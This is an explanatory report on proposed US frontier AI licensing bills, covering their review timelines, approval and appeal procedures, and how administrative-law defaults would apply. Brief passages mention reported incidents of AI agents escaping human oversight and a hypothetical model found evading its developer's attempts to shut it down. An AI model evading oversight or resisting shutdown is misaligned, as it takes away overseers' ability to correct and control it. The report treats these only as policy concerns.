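# Review Timelines and Approval Procedures in Proposed US Frontier AI Licensing Bills

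## What the proposals would require, and where they stand

A frontier AI licensing bill is a proposed US law under which the federal government would examine the most capable AI models before their developers release them, and in some versions could forbid the release. Two senators published the first outline of such a law in September 2023. About ten more proposals have followed, most from members of Congress and one from an advocacy group, and Congress has enacted none of them. Some would require a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Others would give government testers a few weeks with the model, after which the developer could release it. Still others would let officials intervene only after they had found a danger.

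### Why governments consider a check before release

Companies in the United States can sell most products without prior approval, and the law deals with harm afterwards through recalls, fines and lawsuits. New drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors are exceptions. Supporters of the AI bills think the most capable models should be too, partly because the harms they fear are so large. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, international and company rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the US state bills on the subject all cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. They define a catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths, or $1 billion in damage. Supporters also point out that a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot retrieve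 copies of one it has published for download.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called for licensing in 2023. The idea then lost ground, and President Trump's second administration set out to remove AI rules. CSIS dates the shift back toward oversight to April 2026, when the developer Anthropic gave restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, talked of an order under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The order issued in June was much weaker, letting companies choose whether to give the government early access to their models. Meanwhile, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing agreements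 with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Advocates of a statute object to this voluntary arrangement. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others argued that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow. They cited incidents over the summer in which AI agents had escaped human oversight, and called for mandatory independent examination of models.

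Legislators have so far been more cautious. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the most demanding of the state bills, in 2024. Earlier versions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but the signed versions do not. Existing state laws require disclosure rather than approval. SB 53, the RAISE Act and a newer Illinois law rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

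### Four terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. That definition is too loose for a statute, so most of the bills use a numerical threshold instead. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, counting both the original training run and any later substantial modification (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). Under the Act, anyone who has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer.

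A figure of this kind is a compute threshold, the amount of calculation in training above which a bill applies. An operation is one arithmetical step, such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations. A developer knows the amount in advance, and an official can check it without testing the model. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, because as training methods improve, a model below the threshold can outperform an older one above it. Some drafters therefore define the covered models by what they can do, or, as in the FRONTIER Act, let an official change the threshold later.

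Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Most of the frameworks that CSIS compared require developers to protect them, because anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer's safeguards.

Deployment ordinarily means giving people outside the developer access to a model, whether through a website, a paid API, or published weights. The developer's own staff may use the model for months before that. Some drafters want to cover this internal use too, and a bill that covers only deployment would miss it.

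### Five kinds of control

The word "licensing" in the headlines covers several quite different powers.

- A license is a government permission that a developer must hold before it may lawfully train or release a model.
- A review that can end in a prohibition gives officials a set time to examine a model and the power to forbid its release.
- A compulsory evaluation without a verdict obliges the developer to hand over a model for testing, although no official has to pass or fail it.
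- An access period gives government testers a fixed number of days with a model before release, and the developer needs no approval at the end of them.
- An emergency order restricts a model for a limited time after an official finds that it is dangerous.

The kinds of proposal differ in what happens if the government does nothing. A developer that needs a license must keep waiting. Under an access period, the developer may release the model when the period ends. If the government can only issue emergency orders, the developer never had to wait. For the other two kinds, the outcome depends on the drafting, especially on whether the duty to wait ends on a set date or only when the government makes a decision. Some statutes settle this with a deemed-approval rule, which treats a missed deadline as permission.

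An applicant for a license usually has to show that the model is safe, while an official who issues an emergency order has to show that it is dangerous. There is no settled method yet for showing either, so whoever has the burden of proof will often lose.

A bill's label does not reliably indicate what the bill would require. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private assessors who examine developers' safety practices, but developers would not need a license to release a model.

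### The proposals in order

- September 2023: Senators Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) and Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) published a framework for a US AI act. It was an outline without bill text.
- April 2024: Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-R.I.), Jerry Moran (R-Kan.) and Angus King (I-Maine) published a framework on extreme AI risks, also an outline.
- April 2024: The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. No member of Congress introduced it.
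- December 2024: Romney's group, with Senator Maggie Hassan (D-N.H.), introduced S.5616, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It lapsed weeks later, when the 118th Congress ended.
- September 2025: Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S.2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It is still pending.
- July 2026: S.5061 joined it in the Senate. In the House, Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with two more members from each party. The House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page.
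- September 2026: Senator Mark Warner (D-Va.) asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz (R-Texas) objected, as Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported.
- November 2026: Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-Calif.), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Va.) published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
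- December 2026: The same three representatives followed with a discussion draft, which is a text for comment and not yet a bill. On December 3 Senator Adam Schiff (D-Calif.) announced the MONITOR Act in a press release that Targeted News Service carried.

The December texts bring licensing back into consideration after it had looked ruled out. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would require approval before any release of an advanced model. They say it would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law, which suggests that practice has moved some way from the voluntary order of June. They count the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act as the three serious frontier bills currently proposed. Only the SAFE draft has a Republican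 backer. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, but his name is not on her new version.

In September, people close to the talks told reporters that Cruz, Amy Klobuchar (D-Minn.) and the majority leader, John Thune (R-S.D.), were working on a separate bipartisan safety bill in the Senate (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). An Anthropic researcher's resignation had prompted much of the work. Before the election, the negotiators wanted to pair a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues list would override stronger state laws.

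All of these bills will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them under new numbers and start over in committee. Democrats will control both houses from that date. Cruz, who stopped Warner's bill, chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, would by custom succeed him. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the principles she published in October, which include a role for federal testing. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) suggests that the incoming majority already plans to take up the subject. A Democratic Congress makes hearings and committee votes more likely, but most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and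 President Trump can veto whatever passes.

### The rules that apply where a bill is silent

Few of these proposals specify everything that would happen after a refusal or a missed deadline. Where they don't, a developer would still have rights under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets default rules for nearly all federal agencies. Congress can replace any of these defaults in a particular bill.

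The Act defines a license as any agency permit, approval, registration or other form of permission, so a bill that requires an "authorization" still creates a license. An agency must finish license proceedings within a reasonable time. Before it suspends or revokes a license, it must give the holder written notice and a chance to comply, unless the holder acted willfully or public health or safety requires faster action. Officials would presumably invoke the health or safety exception often in AI cases. If a bill calls for a formal hearing, the party seeking the order carries the burden of proof unless the bill provides otherwise. That party is the developer when it applies for a license and the government when it seeks to prohibit a release.

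A developer who wants to sue must normally wait for final agency action. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished deciding, and its decision must have legal consequences. A refused license clearly qualifies. A bad test report may not if it has no legal consequences, so a mandatory evaluation that doesn't end in a binding decision could hurt a developer's reputation and leave it with nothing to appeal. The Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. A bill that gave the President the final decision would therefore take that decision outside the Act.

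In court, judges review the agency's decision under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. They ask whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence, considered the important aspects of the problem and gave an explanation that connects the facts to the decision, not whether they would have decided the same way. The standard authority is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Court added that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and a forecast of what an untried AI model might do is that kind of prediction. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have decided the meaning of statutes for themselves, so a developer has a better chance of winning a dispute over whether a model falls within a bill's definitions.

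If a court finds that the agency did not give adequate reasons for refusing a license, it usually sends the matter back to the agency, which may refuse again with better reasons. The developer can also ask for a stay, which suspends the decision while the case runs. A stay helps considerably against an emergency order, because the model can go back on the market, but it ordinarily achieves little against a refusal, because the developer still has no license.

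The remaining default concerns delay. The Act lets a court order an agency to take a step it has unreasonably delayed, provided the law clearly requires that specific step. Judges weigh several factors from a 1984 appeals court case, *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, including any timetable Congress has set, the stakes for human health, and the agency's competing duties. A statutory deadline helps but does not guarantee an order. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the Food and Drug Administration had missed its 180-day statutory limit for deciding on generic drugs, but the appeals court in Washington declined to step in because an order would only have moved one company to the front of the queue.

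An agency ordinarily keeps its power to act after a deadline passes. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Supreme Court said that courts will not usually impose a consequence for lateness when Congress has not specified one. If a bill requires approval and gives the reviewer 90 days, but does not say what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline, the developer still has no approval on day 91, though it can sue.

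## Licenses for developers: the 2023 and 2024 frameworks and a model bill

A developer that needs a license breaks the law by starting without one, even if nothing goes wrong. Duties to notify an agency, run tests or publish a safety plan are lighter because a developer can meet them itself and then go ahead, while a license depends on someone else's decision.

Drafters can attach the license to a company or to a model. The Federal Aviation Administration does both, certifying airlines as fit to operate and separately certifying each aircraft design. An AI developer with a company license would wait once and could then release any number of models. Model approval would require a wait for every model and lead to arguments over how much a developer can change a model before it counts as a new one. But an agency that has licensed only the company has no routine occasion to examine a particular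 model, and revoking the license would stop all of the company's licensed work at once.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating the large companies that build frontier models instead of the models themselves. US law already regulates companies in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly, and any legal trigger based on a model's features needs constant updating. This argument applies to regulation in general, not only to licensing. Of the three proposals below, the 2023 framework mostly licenses companies, the 2024 framework licenses models, and the model bill requires up to four permits for a single model.

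### The 2023 debate and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Licensing became a prominent idea in Congress on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed safety standards, independent audits, and a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the license. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both and argued for rules on particular uses of AI. Microsoft endorsed licensing for highly capable models later that month. Critics suspected that the large companies wanted licensing to keep out smaller rivals that could not afford to comply.

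Witnesses and analysts often did not specify what the license would cover. For example, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recalled its director's testimony that June about a possible new body "to license AI software", then in the next sentence discussed licensing the firms that develop it.

Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee that heard Altman, and Hawley was its senior Republican. Their framework, which Senator Blumenthal's office published in September 2023, is a short outline with five headings, the first of which is licensing. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programs for risk management,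 pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The body could audit companies that applied.

These conditions cover the developer's procedures. A company would need a testing program, but the outline contains no test that a model must pass. A license would not protect its holder from lawsuits, since the framework also calls for private rights of action against AI companies whose systems cause harm.

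The outline does not specify whether a company needs the license before training, before release, or as soon as it starts work on a covered model. It also sets no deadline for the oversight body, no standard for judging whether a program is good enough, and no hearing or appeal. If Congress gave an agency the powers in the outline without adding such details, the agency would fill the gaps by regulation. It could give itself 30 days or a year to decide, and change the period later. It could treat the four programs as a checklist or judge the quality of each one. A company that was refused a license would have only its default rights under the Administrative Procedure Act.

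The Center for AI Policy supported the framework, but its comment, *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, urged Congress to write specific criteria for which systems need a license and suggested thresholds that the oversight body could adjust over time. The law firm Crowell described the new body as one that would regulate companies that "use" AI, although the licensing paragraph covers only companies that develop it. The missing definitions would have decided most of what a developer needs to know, though the senators could fairly leave them for later because they had published only an outline for a bill. When the two senators introduced a bill in 2025, they chose compulsory evaluation instead of this license.

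The framework partly addresses the concern that licensing would favor large incumbents. It calls for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the licensing body's staff, expressly to limit capture and the revolving door between agency and industry. Such rules might keep officials independent, but they would not reduce the cost of four compliance programs, which would burden a startup more than Microsoft. The framework has no exemption for small developers.

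### The Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework

In April 2024 four other senators sent a narrower outline to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), applies only to models that were trained using more than 10^26 operations and are either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. It would not cover facial recognition.

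The framework would require companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing hardware to report big purchases and vet their customers. A developer would have to notify the oversight body before starting a training run, build in safeguards, and meet cybersecurity standards meant to prevent theft or leaks of the model. It would need a license to release the model, after an evaluation, but not to train it. A developer could therefore lawfully finish and hold a dangerous model before any official examined it, and the public would depend on the developer's security until then.

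The evaluation would consider only whether the model has "sufficient safeguards" against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks, so an official could not refuse a license because a model was biased or threatened jobs. But the framework does not define "sufficient", so the agency would have wide discretion within those four subjects. The licenses also come in tiers, which would give the agency options besides approval and refusal. It could let a developer publish the weights of a low-risk model but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers or a limited public release. A developer that was refused a license for full release could still sell its model in a restricted form.

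The senators listed an interagency body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency as possible decision-makers, without choosing one. They set no deadline and described no appeal, so the choice of institution would matter a great deal. Their example of an interagency body is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security. It has 45 days for a review and normally another 45 for an investigation. The president then has 15 days to decide, and courts cannot review the merits of that decision. The framework cites the committee as a model of coordination but does not adopt its timetable or its limits on courts. If Congress chose Commerce or Energy and added no rules of its own, the only time limit would be the Administrative Procedure Act's "reasonable time", and a developer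 refused a license could sue under the ordinary rules.

*Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the proposal but objected that its four risks were too few. It argued that the framework dealt with misuse and neglected the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems, which could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people. If evaluators found that a model evaded its developer's attempts to shut it down, they would have no ground to refuse a license unless they could connect the finding to one of the four risks.

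The framework's defenders can reply that the senators chose a narrow scope on purpose. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the announcement from Senator Reed's office, says the framework aims to keep foreign adversaries and other bad actors from misusing AI without hampering American innovation. It also says the rules would apply only to models more advanced than any that then existed. The framework tells the oversight body to study new risks and report them to Congress, so Congress, not the agency, would have to add loss of control to the test. This protects developers from an agency expanding the test by regulation, but amending the law could easily take longer than developing the next model. The senators' next step, S.5616 in December 2024, replaced the license with a timed review.

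### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

Of the three proposals, only the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act is written as a statute, so only it has a timetable. The Center for AI Policy published it on April 9, 2024, and invited congressional offices to use all or part of it on its web page *Model Legislation* (2024). That month, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, publishing as thezvi, went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*. Section 4 would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an administrator appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. A developer would then go through the following steps:

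1. **Classification (section 3).** A system trained with fewer than 10^24 operations starts as low-concern and carries no duties. At or above that figure it is medium-concern, unless it meets the criteria for a higher tier. A high-concern system has at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or is at or very near the frontier of AI development.
2. **Registration (section 7).** The developer of a medium-concern system files a training plan in advance, including the most compute it will use, and tests the system every month. If the system scores 80% on any of the listed benchmarks, the developer must stop training and report, because the system now counts as high-concern.
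3. **Application (section 8).** A high-concern system needs separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights, and deployment. A deployment permit covers one final version of the model and a specified set of users. A substantial change to either requires a new application.
4. **Scoring (section 8(e) to (k)).** Officials score each application against published criteria, which the agency updates at least once a year. For deployment these include evidence that the system is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably behaves as intended, as well as the developer's plan for shutting it down and the danger of its helping to make weapons. The developer's resources and reputation also count.
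5. **Decision (section 10).** Three "AI judges", who are human officials despite the name, decide the application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. The agency picks the three at random for each application. They can approve or refuse, attach conditions or request revisions.
6. **Appeal (section 11).** The developer can appeal to a board with fixed membership, which may consider the issues afresh instead of deferring to the panel. After that it can go to court.

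The 60-day limit applies to each application. A developer possesses weights as soon as training begins, so it would presumably need the hardware, training and weights permits before it started. If it filed for all three together and the panels used their full time, it would wait 60 days. The deployment permit covers the finished version, so another 60 days of review would follow training. The total would be 120 days, not counting any appeal or request for revisions. If the developer had to file for each permit in turn, the total would be 240 days.

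The bill provides for cases where the agency lacks the capacity to decide within 60 days. The account by thezvi mentions no provision that turns a missed deadline into a permit. Under section 15, using or improving a frontier model without a permit is a misdemeanor punishable by six months to a year in prison. Training a model after a refusal is a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years. A developer whose panel was late would therefore have to keep waiting or sue.

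Section 8(d) offers a faster route, with a form under two pages long. The bill lists self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators as examples of systems that should qualify. thezvi objected that the list sorts systems by purpose, when the danger depends on what a system can do. An image generator might have capabilities that its purpose does not suggest.

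"Extremely high-concern" systems would face a much longer wait. Section 9 gives the agency 12 months after enactment to define the category and 30 months to write the requirements for deploying these systems. The factors for the agency to consider include whether the developer has mathematical proof of robust alignment and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. thezvi expected no system in the category to meet the requirements, so in practice the rule would be a ban until safety methods improved.

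Emergency powers could interrupt the timetable at any stage. Under section 16, the president could declare an AI emergency for up to 365 days, and only Congress could extend it. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits or halt frontier AI work. The administrator could also act alone for a shorter period, the length of which was disputed.

### The dispute over the model bill

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, attacked the bill in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, claiming that it would regulate everything from weather forecasting to weapons, let the administrator shut down the frontier industry for six months on his own authority, and require open-source projects to track every user's identity. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, replied in a letter to the magazine that the bill explicitly exempts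 benign systems such as weather models, that emergency powers lapse after two months unless the president approves them, and that open-source projects would pay no application fees and would get fair treatment.

Green-Lowe's figure of two months is the more specific one, because it comes with the condition that ends the power, and he ran the organization that wrote the bill. On weather models, the two men were partly addressing different provisions. The bill exempts low-concern systems, but it also puts weather forecasting on the fast-track list, and the developer of a system on that list would still need to file a short form. On open source, Green-Lowe's reply does not address Chilson's point. An exemption from fees does not affect identity checks, and the criteria for a weights permit include the developer's knowledge of who its customers are. A developer that publishes its weights for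 anyone to download cannot know that. Section 8(k) forbids an automatic refusal of open-source systems, but they would score badly on several other criteria too, since a developer cannot shut down or monitor copies it no longer controls.

Chilson also objected that the bill would restrict the courts and shorten the time for appeals. Section 6(i) supports his point about the courts. If the agency tightened a definition or a scoring criterion, a court could set the change aside only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Ordinarily a court asks only whether the agency gave adequate reasons. The higher standard could make many license refusals hard to overturn, because applicants would have little chance of overturning the criteria behind them. Section 6(f) would let a new rule skip the usual 60-day wait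 for congressional review if the agency found that waiting would add to a major security risk. thezvi defended both provisions, the first with some reluctance, and noted that Congress could still strike down a rule after it took effect. But he agreed with Chilson about another clause, which would let the agency reissue a rule that Congress had rejected after changing one material threshold or consequence by 20%, and thought the Center should delete it.

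Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the whole scheme an unconstitutional prior restraint, the legal term for a government ban on speech before publication. In reply, thezvi made a joke but gave no counterargument. Duffield assumed in his remark, without arguing for it, that releasing a model is a form of speech.

thezvi, who supported most of the bill, thought its appeals process favored developers too much. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. He thought the worse mistake in licensing was to allow a dangerous model, yet the bill gave developers several chances. A developer could also resubmit its application and draw a new random panel. Jules Robins, a reader who worked through the text, pointed out that a second official inside the agency would have legal standing to contest decisions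 that were not cautious enough, which meets part of this objection. Both refusals and approvals could therefore be challenged, but the developer would have a less certain end date.

The Center for AI Policy later revised its approach in a second model bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. According to the Center, the bill would have independent auditors examine a model before its developer could get a deployment permit.

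### OpenAI's change of position

By then OpenAI had stopped supporting licenses. In May 2025, two years after proposing a licensing agency, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for the country's lead in AI.

OpenAI's current position, set out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is less hostile to regulation than that testimony. The company wants Congress to require that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, evaluate the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. Congress would set a time limit for the evaluation, but OpenAI doesn't suggest a number of days. If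 CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without a finished evaluation and without penalty, whereas under the Center's model bill a staff shortage at the agency would delay the developer.

OpenAI argues that a new institution should take on duties only as it becomes able to handle them, and that safety testing should not depend on a single gatekeeper. It also says that democratic governments, not companies, should decide the pace of AI development. These positions are hard to reconcile if the government cannot stop a release. OpenAI responds that evaluations would give lawmakers the information to decide whether stronger rules are needed. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the plan reasonable because testing by a civilian agency, mostly without classified work,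 would keep it from becoming a licensing regime.

The plan includes two of Altman's three 2023 proposals, safety standards and independent audits, but not the license. A company that disagreed with CAISI's findings would have to rely on its published response, because there would be no binding decision to appeal.

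## A 90-day review that can end in a prohibition

When Senator Romney's group turned its April 2024 outline into a bill, it dropped the license. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S.5616, would let an official review a model for up to 90 days and then forbid its release. Unlike the two Senate outlines, the bill sets a deadline for almost every step, from the first review to the last appeal inside the government.

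The official would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, whom the president would appoint with the Senate's consent. The Under Secretary would run an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, which the Commerce Department would have to set up within 180 days of enactment.

### Which models the bill covers

The bill covers much the same models as the April outline, namely those trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either broadly capable or designed for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber operations. It adds the condition that the model be "accessible to users in the United States".

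The added condition brings in foreign companies whose models Americans can use. But nobody outside the developer can use an unreleased model, so on a literal reading the definition leaves out the models that the office is supposed to review before release. A court would probably avoid that result, because the bill's duties fall on people "seeking to deploy" a covered model.

The bill uses "deploy" in its ordinary sense, so a company could use a model internally indefinitely. Anyone who fine-tunes a covered model (trains it further for a particular purpose) also counts as its developer, so a firm that adapted another company's model and sold the result might need its own test and notice. The bill has no rule for when an altered model becomes a new one, so a developer that updates its model every month could not tell from the text whether it had to submit one notice a year or twelve.

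The Secretary of Commerce would have to send Congress any recommended changes to the definition at least every two years, but could not make them. The threshold would stay at 10^26 until Congress amended the law.

### The test that the developer runs

The sponsors called the evaluation a "take-home test". The Under Secretary would have a year from enactment to write it, in coordination with eight named agencies including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency. The developer would then run the test on its own model and send in the results.

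The test can cover only CBRN and cyber risks, so the office could not require a test of whether a model resists being shut down unless that test bore on one of those risks. MIRI objected that the April outline neglected loss of control, and that objection applies equally to the bill. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, described the bill as a safeguard against "misuse and misalignment", which overstates how much it covers misalignment.

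To measure the listed risks, the Under Secretary would first set a "baseline risk", meaning a person's ability to create a CBRN or cyber threat without access to a covered frontier model. The evaluation would then assess whether the model raises the risk above that level. Suppose volunteers with a search engine complete 20% of the steps in a stand-in for weapons work, and similar volunteers with the model complete 35%. In that case, the model would have added 15 percentage points.

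That number depends heavily on who the volunteers are. A model might help a novice a great deal and a trained virologist hardly at all, and the bill lets the Under Secretary choose the volunteers. The comparison also ignores covered models already on sale. A new model no more dangerous than five existing ones would still score above the baseline, and its developer could fairly complain that keeping it off the market would protect nobody. But if the baseline included covered models, every release would raise it for the next one, and small increases could add up to a large one without being visible in any single review. The baseline does include models below the compute threshold, so it would rise as they improved.

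A model that scored above the baseline could still pass if it had "sufficient safeguards" against producing dangerous outputs. The Under Secretary would write standardized rubrics for judging those safeguards. The rubrics would have to define "sufficient", because the bill, like the April outline, does not. The Under Secretary would have to send them to Congress within a year of enactment, but would not have to publish them or consult developers about them.

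The procedure also depends on regulations that the Under Secretary must issue within the same year, because the developer's duty to run the test arises under them. If the regulations were late, no developer would have to submit results, and the office would have nothing to review.

### The review and its clock

Once the developer has its results, it sends them to the Under Secretary with a written notice. The Under Secretary "may" then open a review. If the office decides not to, the bill does not require it to tell the developer.

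In a review, the Under Secretary would apply the rubrics to the results, decide whether the developer had sufficiently mitigated the risks, and check that it had complied with the rest of the Act. The office could consult other agencies and demand additional materials, but the bill gives it no express right to run its own tests on the model. Unless "materials" includes access to the model, the reviewers would have to rely on the developer's tests, and a developer that looked carelessly for dangerous capabilities might do better in the review than one that looked thoroughly.

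The review must end within 90 days of the date the Under Secretary accepts the notice, which may be later than the date the developer sends it. S.5616 doesn't define acceptance or set a time limit for it, so a busy office could hold a notice as incomplete for weeks before the 90 days began. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, to which the sponsors compared their review, also counts from acceptance. Congress dealt with the resulting delays in 2018 by giving that committee ten business days to accept a notice or comment on it, provided the companies concede that it has jurisdiction. Under S.5616, the 90 days would not stop while the office waited for materials it had requested, so a slow reply would leave the reviewers less time.

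The Under Secretary must tell the developer the result within five days of finishing the review. The Under Secretary may prohibit deployment after determining that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" CBRN or cyber risks to national security, but must first notify the developer of that finding within the same five days.

The Under Secretary has to make a finding of danger to prohibit a release, so a review that reached no conclusion would leave the developer free to release. In that sense the government has the burden of proof. In practice the developer would have to produce nearly all the evidence, and an official could treat thin evidence of safeguards as a sign that they were insufficient.

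Breaking the bill's other rules is not a ground for prohibition. If reviewers found that a developer had a safe model but poor cybersecurity, the office could fine the company but could not block the release. The bill also has no option between prohibition and release. The April outline would have let officials restrict a risky model to vetted customers. To get that result under S.5616, they would have to prohibit the model and wait for the developer to propose a narrower release.

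The bill also has no provision for reconsidering a clearance. It requires another review only when a refused developer asks for one. If researchers discovered a dangerous capability six months after the office cleared a model, the Under Secretary would have to argue that the original notice still allowed a review, even though the 90 days had long since run out.

### Recourse inside the government

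A refused developer would get an explanation and any technical feedback the Under Secretary thought appropriate. The bill does not require a written explanation, although a developer planning an appeal would want one.

The developer could then request a rereview by the same office. The Under Secretary would have to prioritize it over other work and complete it within 90 days of receiving the request. The developer could make the request without changing the model, but would then have little reason to expect a different answer. After a second refusal, the developer would have the same right to a rereview, and the bill sets no limit on the number of attempts.

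The developer could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, the Under Secretary's superior, who would have 90 days to "confirm or change" the decision. The bill does not require a hearing or specify grounds for appeal. It leaves the design of the appeal process to the Under Secretary, whose decisions would be under appeal.

The table gives the latest day each step could end, counting from acceptance of the notice and assuming the developer files each request on the day it learns the previous result.

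| Step | Time allowed | Appeal at once | Rereview, then appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 90 days | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Notice of result | 5 days | Day 95 | Day 95 |
| Rereview | 90 days | – | Day 185 |
| Notice of second result | 5 days | – | Day 190 |
| Secretary's decision | 90 days | Day 185 | Day 280 |

A refusal followed by a direct appeal would therefore take up to 185 days, or about six months. With a rereview first, it would take up to 280 days, or a little over nine months. A real case would take longer because the developer also needs time. If it spent 30 days strengthening the model's safeguards before asking for a rereview and 14 days writing its appeal, the Secretary's answer could come as late as day 324. The original test and any wait for acceptance would add to that.

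Nothing in the text prevents a developer from requesting a rereview and appealing on the same day. Both answers would then be due by day 190. The bill has no rule for what happens if the Secretary confirms a prohibition that the Under Secretary has just decided to lift.

### Whether a developer could release before the review ended

Section 9(a) forbids deploying a covered model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited, but no provision expressly forbids deployment during a review. A developer could run the test, send its notice and publish the model the next day, and it would have a good argument that it had broken no law.

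The argument that developers must wait for the review to end before deploying relies on context. The bill calls the procedure a "pre-deployment review", and the power to prohibit deployment is much less useful if deployment has already happened. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers would have to give the office a 90-day window, which suggests that readers at the time expected a wait. But the bill clearly requires only the developer's own evaluation to come before deployment. Prison sentences also depend on section 9(a), and courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor.

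The sponsors may have intended this result. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a press release from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, listed "a presumption of approval" among the bill's features. That phrase does not appear in the bill, and the closest provision is the rule that a model is lawful until an official prohibits it. If the sponsors meant something more, such as an instruction to approve in doubtful cases, they left it out of the bill, and a press release would not bind the Under Secretary.

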